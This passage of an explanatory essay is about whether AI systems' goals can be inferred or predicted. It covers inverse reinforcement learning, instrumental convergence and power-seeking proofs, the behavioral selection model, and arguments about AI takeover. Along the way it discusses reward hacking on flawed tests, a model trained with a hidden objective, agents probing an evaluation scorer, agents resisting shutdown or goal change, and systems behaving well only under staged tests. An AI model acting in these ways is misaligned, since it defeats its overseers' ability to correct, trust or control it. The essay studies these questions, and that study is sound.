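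Hallgren builds on this by treating goal ascription as compression. The best model of an agent balances brevity against accuracy, and both can be measured in bits. Suppose a robot makes 1,000 moves, each in one of four directions. Listing them takes 2 bits a move, or 2,000 bits. The rule "It takes the shortest route to its charger" might take 200 bits to state precisely. If the robot departs from this rule 30 times, each exception takes about 12 bits to record (10 to identify the move and nearly 2 to give the direction taken instead), so the total is about 560 bits. A longer theory, that the robot wants to reach the charger but also avoids the rug, might take 300 bits and leave ten exceptions, for a total of about 420. The longer theory is better on this measure, even though it ascribes a messier goal.

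Sometimes the best compression mentions no goals at all. Hallgren discusses colonies of bacteria under attack from an antibiotic, in which some cells make costly defences that protect their neighbours and others lie dormant until the danger passes. This looks like military planning. Evolutionary biologists predict it with an equation for the share *x* of the population that follows a given strategy:

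rate of change of *x* = *x* × (*f* − average *f*)

Here *f* is the growth rate of the cells that follow the strategy, so the calculation doesn't require deciding whether the bacteria are trying to survive. If resistant cells make up 10 per cent of a colony and grow at 0.5 per hour while the rest grow at 0.1, the average growth rate is 0.14, and the resistant share initially rises by 0.1 × (0.5 − 0.14) = 0.036, or 3.6 percentage points, per hour.

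On this view, it is a mistake to ask what a language model *really* wants apart from which description best predicts its behavior. This is sensible for anyone who only needs to predict the model in conditions like those they have observed. It becomes risky when two descriptions fit everything the model has done but imply different goals.

### Three agents who act alike

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows how hard it can be to infer a person's goals from her behavior. It concerns machines that learn what people want by watching them, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. Such a machine has to work out two unknowns from one set of observations. The first is the person's reward function, R, which gives a number to each action in each situation according to how much she values it. The second is her planner,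 which is whatever turns her values into actions, including all her biases and mistakes.

Suppose a woman reaches a fork in the path every morning. She turns right towards the station on weekdays and left towards the lake at weekends. At least three accounts of her fit this perfectly:

| What she values | How she chooses | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| R: the station on weekdays, the lake at weekends | Takes the option she values most | Station on weekdays, lake at weekends |
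| −R: the lake on weekdays, the station at weekends | Takes the option she values least | Station on weekdays, lake at weekends |
| Nothing | Follows a fixed habit | Station on weekdays, lake at weekends |

The trick works for any behaviour. Let *p*(R) be what a planner *p* does when it has the reward function R, and let −*p* be the contrary planner, which does with any reward function what *p* would do with its opposite. Then −*p*(−R) = *p*(−(−R)) = *p*(R), because the two reversals cancel. A planner that ignores its reward function and follows a fixed habit is compatible with every reward function. So if we know nothing about the planner, we can't rule out any reward function from its behaviour.

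Watching her for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what she would do in every possible situation, and the three accounts still fit. This ambiguity affects how to help her, unlike the harmless ambiguity between a set of values and the same values doubled, which lead to the same choices. Someone who wanted to help the first woman would give her a lift to the station on a Monday, while the second woman would be better off if her car keys disappeared. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show how large a helper's regret can be, where regret is the difference between the value the helper could have produced for the person and the value it did produce. Whatever the helper does, some reward function that fits the person's behaviour makes its regret at least half as large as the greatest regret possible.

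Most people will feel that the contrary woman is a silly hypothesis, and that a preference for simple explanations would get rid of her. This is the step that Armstrong and Mindermann are mainly concerned to block. They measure simplicity by description length, and they reason as follows:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can compute the behaviour by applying one to the other, which takes only a short piece of extra code. No account of the behaviour can therefore be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself.
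2. Anyone who has a description of the behaviour can turn it into the habit account with another short piece of code, which says "do this, and value nothing".
3. The habit account is therefore about as short as any account can be.
4. Reversing both the planner and the reward function takes only a few more bits, so the contrary account is about as short as the sensible one.

Suppose the shortest description of everything a man would ever do takes 1,000,000 bits, and the extra code takes 100. The habit account then takes at most 1,000,100 bits. The sensible account must specify which of his actions are mistakes and how large each mistake is. If the behaviour doesn't already contain this information, the total might be 1,050,000 bits. A learner that halves a hypothesis's prior probability for each extra bit would then give the habit account a prior at least 2⁴⁹⁹⁰⁰ times as high as the sensible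 account's.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible account is longer. They support this by pointing to how much detail it would have to contain. In one experiment, the amount people offered for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account of what these people really valued would have to say exactly how much the digits had changed each offer. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, both between and within cultures, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. So the choice of one account over another seems to carry information about whoever is judging, which the behaviour alone could not supply.

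The argument also depends on the programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible account takes a single bit, but they would have to know the sensible account already. Counting running time as well as length does not make the sensible account simplest, because the habit account is as quick to run as the behaviour. Some people have proposed that the planner and the reward function should be equally complex, which excludes the three crude accounts. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that one could combine the crude accounts, using habit for half of the situations and a made-up reward function for the rest.

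### What else an observer can use

Their reply is that observers need "normative assumptions" about which values are likely or what counts as roughly rational. They think this is "no reason for despair". People constantly judge each other's aims and often agree, so they must already share such assumptions. Davidson's principle of charity serves the same purpose. It has an interpreter reject any account that makes a person absurd, which rules out the contrary woman because she gets everything wrong.

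Machine learning researchers usually assume that people choose better options more often than worse ones. In the standard version, the probability of an action is proportional to *e* raised to the power of its value. If tidying the kitchen has a value of 2 to a man and leaving it has a value of 0, he will tidy it with probability *e*² ÷ (*e*² + 1), or about 88 per cent. An observer can also use the model to infer values from behaviour, so a man who tidies 88 per cent of the time must value tidying more. The assumption excludes the contrary planner, but it treats every mistake as random. If a man on a diet eats a packet of biscuits every night and regrets it every morning, the observer will conclude that he does not care about the diet. Researchers have dealt with some such cases by adding particular biases to the model, such as overweighting the near future, but each addition is another assumption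 about which of his actions to count as mistakes.

These assumptions may be reasonable for people, who resemble one another, but it is less obvious that they hold for machines. The studies of language models' preferences assumed that the outcome a model picks in its answers is the one it favours, and the answers could not have shown this assumption to be false.

An observer can also learn about an agent's goals by examining how it makes decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a hand of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, which only four tens can beat, and Bob has been betting as if he had them. She calls, which means she matches his bet and they show their cards. She may want the money and expect to win, because she has worked out from the cards that four tens are very unlikely. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him with a big win, and expect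 to lose because his confidence suggests he has the tens. The same call is therefore consistent with two rewards, one exactly the negative of the other. If Alice were a program, an observer could tell which explanation was right by checking whether the program estimates her chances of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether it calls when those chances are high or low.

This works only if one can tell which part of the program represents the chance of winning. A trained network lacks the labels that programmers give their variables, and supplying them is the hard part of interpretability. There has been some progress. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), a paper from Anthropic, describes a model that researchers trained to pursue a concealed aim, which was to exploit known errors in the system that scored its answers. Four teams tried to find out what was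 wrong with it. The three with access to its weights and training data succeeded, while the one that could only talk to it failed. The teams knew there was something to find, which made the task easier than checking an ordinary model. *From personas to intentions* discusses combining evidence in a similar way, using a model's behaviour, its explanations and traces of its internal activity to reconstruct the principles it implicitly follows.

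Like Rice's theorem about programs, the result rules out a general method but leaves particular cases open. It shows that one kind of evidence is insufficient, and observers of an AI system usually have other kinds. It also doesn't undermine Dennett's stance as a way of predicting an agent that stays the same, since all three accounts of the woman on the path predict the same walk tomorrow. Their predictions differ when the agent changes. Teaching her to be better at getting what she values would leave her walk unchanged if the first account is true, but reverse it if the second is. Developers keep making AI systems better at getting results, so extrapolating from today's models to more capable ones requires knowing which part of their behaviour comes from their goals and which part from the current limits of their abilities.

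### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Some predictions about capable agents require very little detail about their minds. Someone watching a grandmaster play a beginner can be nearly certain that the grandmaster will win without knowing what moves he will make. If she could predict all his moves, she could play as well as he does. Yudkowsky has used this example since at least 2008 to argue that people can foresee where an intelligent agent will steer events without foreseeing how.

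Chess players have even turned it into a formula. In the Elo system each player has a rating, and a player whose rating is *d* points higher than the opponent's should score, on average (with a draw counting as half a point):

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

In chess's Elo rating system, a player with a 400-point lead has an expected score of about 0.91, and one with an 800-point lead has about 0.99. These predictions use only one number for each player, with no details of what they know about openings or endgames. A mind too complex to predict in detail can therefore still be predictable in some ways that matter.

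However, it does not bear on claim D, because the formula assumes that both players are trying to win. A father who wants his daughter to beat him will lose to her despite a rating 1,500 points higher, and his skill will help him make the loss look real. The rating measures how well a player can pursue a goal, which the tournament rules set. If an AI system's goals are unknown, an observer has only a measure of its capability. Predicting anything from that alone requires a reason to think that agents with very different final goals will share at least some intermediate ones.

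### Goals that serve many other goals

The usual reason for thinking so is that some things are useful for almost any purpose. Someone planning to cure a disease and someone planning to rob a bank could both use more money, and both need to stay alive. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and resources as instrumental goals that a wide range of agents would pursue, and he called this instrumental convergence. If he is right, people can predict a good deal about an advanced agent without knowing its final goal. One alarming prediction is that an agent that wants to survive has a reason to stop people from switching it off.

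*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves part of this mathematically. Its agents act in environments with a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. Suppose a robot in a corridor can go left and shut down permanently, or go right and stay forever in the workshop, the kitchen or the garden. It maximizes only its long-run average reward, so it will head for whichever of these four final states has the highest number.

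The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 4 in only six of them, and in the other 18 the robot does best to go right. The general proof takes each reward function that makes shutdown best and swaps the rewards of shutdown and the workshop, which gives a different reward function that makes the workshop best. Reward functions that favour shutdown can therefore never be in the majority, whatever numbers one starts with. With 1,000 places to stay instead of three, shutdown would be best for only one reward function in 1,001.

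Turner and colleagues similarly define power as the average reward, across many reward functions, that an agent could obtain from a state if it acted perfectly. If every state's reward is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1, a robot that has shut down gets ½ on average, since it must take whatever reward shutdown has. A robot that can choose between two places to stay gets ⅔, the expected value of the higher of two such numbers, and one that can choose among three gets ¾. Going right therefore gives the robot more power, as well as being best for most reward functions. The same reasoning applies to Pac-Man. An agent about to be eaten by a ghost can reach only the "game over" state, whereas a surviving one can reach thousands of final situations. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, although hardly any of them resemble the game's usual score.

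These theorems describe optimal behavior. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that even superhuman trained agents are rarely optimal and usually cannot observe everything around them, though they expect the main conclusions to carry over. They also say they do not yet understand when an agent that gains power in this sense takes it from others. "Most reward functions" gives equal weight to every way of assigning the rewards, whereas designers try to choose a good one. If a company deliberately rewards its robot for shutting down at six o'clock, it does not matter that 18 of the 24 reward functions would have had the opposite effect.

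### Does a random goal lead to a grab for power?

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow tests the argument in *Instrumental Divergence*. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, grants that her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks what she would be likely to do if she were perfectly rational.

Gallow first separates two claims that discussions of the subject often merge. Having vast resources may be *valuable* for Sia even if it is not *rational* for her to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his aims, but he is not going to try to become one, because it would take a lot of time and he would probably fail. If Sia's only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, stopping to develop advanced technology would just delay her. Nor can we assume that acquiring resources would have few downsides for a superintelligence, because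 a downside is something an agent does not want, and by hypothesis nobody knows what Sia does not want.

Gallow's model independently assigns a random degree of desirability to each complete way the world could be, so for any two acts, the agent, Sia, is as likely to prefer the first as the second. With three or more acts, some can be more likely than others to rank highest, and Gallow finds three such biases.

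The first favours acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to several worlds, its expected utility is an average of their random values, and averages tend to fall near the middle. When these values follow a bell curve, the spread of an act's expected utility is proportional to the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities of its outcomes. That square root is 1 for an act with a certain result, about 0.71 for a coin toss and 0.1 for an act with 100 equally likely results. An act with a wide spread is more likely to be either the best option or the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, three acts have probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being chosen.

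Sia is also biased towards keeping her present desires. Suppose she will be able to choose between two prizes if she keeps her desires, but will take the first prize if they change. She could then end up with either prize and her desires intact, or with the first prize and her desires changed. If these three outcomes have the same chance of being the one she now likes best, she will keep her desires two times out of three. The third bias is towards acts that give her more choices later. If she is shown a new prize each day for ten days, and must either take it and stop or wait for the next, she will take the first only if she likes it more than all nine others.

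This last result is close to the theorem about the corridor, so the dispute is mostly over how the mathematics applies to real decisions. Gallow points out that a bias towards having more choices can favour risking death. Suppose that Sia can stop playing and be safe, or play a round of Russian roulette after which, if she survives, she faces the same choice again. Playing leads to more choices, so the bias favours it, other things being equal. An attempt to seize power might open up many later choices, but it would also leave a great deal to chance, because nobody knows how people would respond. In a comment on a draft of the paper, Gallow wrote that he had no idea whether the bias towards more choices or the bias against leaving things to chance would be stronger. An action can also be more likely than each of the alternatives and still be unlikely. A person asked for a number up to a billion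 is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but will probably say neither.

Other philosophers have questioned parts of the thesis that Gallow accepts. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025) denies that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. A man who gives up his plan to run a marathon has not failed to take the means to his end, because running it is no longer his end. This seems right about what makes someone irrational, but the prediction requires only that an agent deciding now whether to let people change its goals will judge the change by the goals it has now. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, claims that the whole argument depends on what counts as *promoting* a goal. Taking over the dairy industry might raise the chance of a successful milk delivery from 99.9 to 99.91 per cent, and it matters a good deal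 whether an agent that wants to deliver milk has a reason to do everything that helps by that much.

The weakest part of Gallow's argument is the assumption that desires are random. His model makes the value of each world independent of the rest, so an agent that likes a world with 100 paperclips is no more likely than any other to like a world with 101. Most such desires have no more pattern than the utility functions that can fit any behaviour, and few people would call them goals. An agent that wants more of something values similar worlds similarly, and it may have much more use for resources than Gallow's agent, Sia, does. Whether trained agents are like this depends on which goals training produces, and we can't learn that by counting possible goals.

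### Forecasts from training

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model in 2025 as a way to answer this question. They treat training as a process that selects for behaviour, and ask which motives would cause the behaviour that gets selected.

Suppose a company trains a programming agent by rewarding it whenever its code passes a set of tests. The agent could be motivated to write good software or to make the tests pass. Both motives lead to the same behaviour as long as the tests are sound. But if one test in ten is flawed, so that good software fails it and a trick passes it, the first motive earns a reward only 90 per cent of the time. Suppose also that each motive's influence grows in proportion to the reward it earns, as the shares of competing bacteria do. If the first motive starts with 90 per cent of the influence, the two will be about level after 21 rounds,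 and the second will have about 96 per cent after 50. These numbers are only a rough illustration, because training adjusts weights and does not breed copies. A forecaster who knew about the flawed tests could predict the direction of the change without examining the network's internals.

A third possible motive is to stay in use long enough to pursue some quite different aim. An agent with this motive would also make the tests pass, as long as that served its aim. Selection cannot separate this motive from the second, because the two earn the same rewards. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes once the system is in use. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's problem again, where it matters most. The same post describes the model as quite predictive in the short to medium term, but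 notes that it leaves out how an AI system's motives might change as the system reflects on them.

Knowing what selection starts from may also help predict an agent's goals. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a language model first learns from its training text to simulate many characters, and that later training picks out and refines one of them, the Assistant that users talk to. If so, a forecaster can greatly narrow the range of likely goals, because the Assistant's motives will resemble those of a character people might write about. They recommend reasoning about AI systems in human terms and adding stories about admirable AI characters to the training text. This account is more hopeful than the one with random desires, and researchers can test its predictions. But it may hold less well as companies rely more on training by reward, which can push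 a model towards behaviour that no character in its training text displays.

Explaining an agent's motives after it acts is easier than forecasting them. In August 2026, METR judged that OpenAI's agents in the July incident seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked, but it inferred this after the incident.

### Unpredictable goals and predictable danger

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, accept something close to claim D and draw the bleakest conclusion from it. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues roughly like this:

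1. Engineers do not write an AI system's goals. They adjust its weights until it performs well.
2. Many different goals would lead to good performance in training, and which of them a system ends up with depends on details that nobody understands or controls.
3. These goals come apart when the system becomes more capable and has new options.
4. Very few of them are best served by a world in which people flourish, and nearly all of them are easier to reach with more resources and without human interference.
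5. A system far more capable than people would therefore take what it needs, and people would die.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the second and third steps mainly with evolution, which left people with a taste for sugar. People then invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. An observer who knew only what evolution selected for could hardly have predicted artificial sweeteners. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, an advanced AI's final goals will be just as surprising, but the outcome will be predictable, like losing a chess game to a much stronger player.

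The fourth step is a strong form of instrumental convergence, so Gallow's objections apply to it. Training may produce goals that favour acquiring resources more often than random desires do, but it may also bring those goals closer to what people want. The argument works only if training has the first effect without much of the second.

Critics have also disputed the inference from "many goals fit the training" to "the result is unpredictable". In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope pointed out that similar reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalise. The network that learned to add on a 113-hour clock saw 30 per cent of the sums. There are more than 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ ways to fill in answers to the others, and all but one of them contain a mistake. Judging by that count, the network should have failed, yet it got nearly all the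 unseen sums right, because training strongly favours some solutions over others. This is a good reply to the counting argument, but it is less effective against the example of sweeteners, where the process also favoured some solutions and still produced tastes that did not match what it had selected for. The clock problem also has one right answer that happens to be simple, and nobody knows whether "do what the designers intended" is simpler for a network to learn than "do what scores well".

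The philosopher William MacAskill, who reviewed the book in 2025, was among those who thought it relies too heavily on the comparison with evolution. Unlike evolution, developers have intentions about how their systems will behave in new conditions. They can also test a model in thousands of unusual situations, look inside it and retrain it if they dislike what they find. A system with slightly wrong goals need not be deadly, since people with rather different values manage to live together. Defenders of the book can reply that people live together partly because none of them is powerful enough to ignore the rest.

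Writers have drawn different conclusions from the same premise. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that humans occupy a tiny part of the space of possible minds, and he inferred that an AI's goals would probably be alien and hence dangerous. Gallow takes a more extreme version of the premise, in which desires are drawn purely at random, and finds three weak biases that do not make catastrophe the default outcome. Sohl-Dickstein expected the messiness of minds to make AI systems undermine their own plans, so that they would cause accidents more than conquests. Their conclusions differ because they also hold different beliefs about whether an arbitrary goal is likely to need the world's resources and whether an agent with arbitrary goals will pursue them consistently. Knowing only that an AI system's goals depend on accidents of its training is therefore no reason to be either frightened or reassured.

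Claim D can be tested for much of what AI systems do. Before a training run, researchers could write down which motives they expect, including how the model will behave when the tests have flaws, and compare the forecast with the result. Repeated success would be strong evidence against the claim. The motive that Yudkowsky and Soares fear most is harder to test because it would appear only when a system had a real opportunity to take control. Nobody can safely provide that opportunity, and a system that recognised a staged one might behave perfectly.
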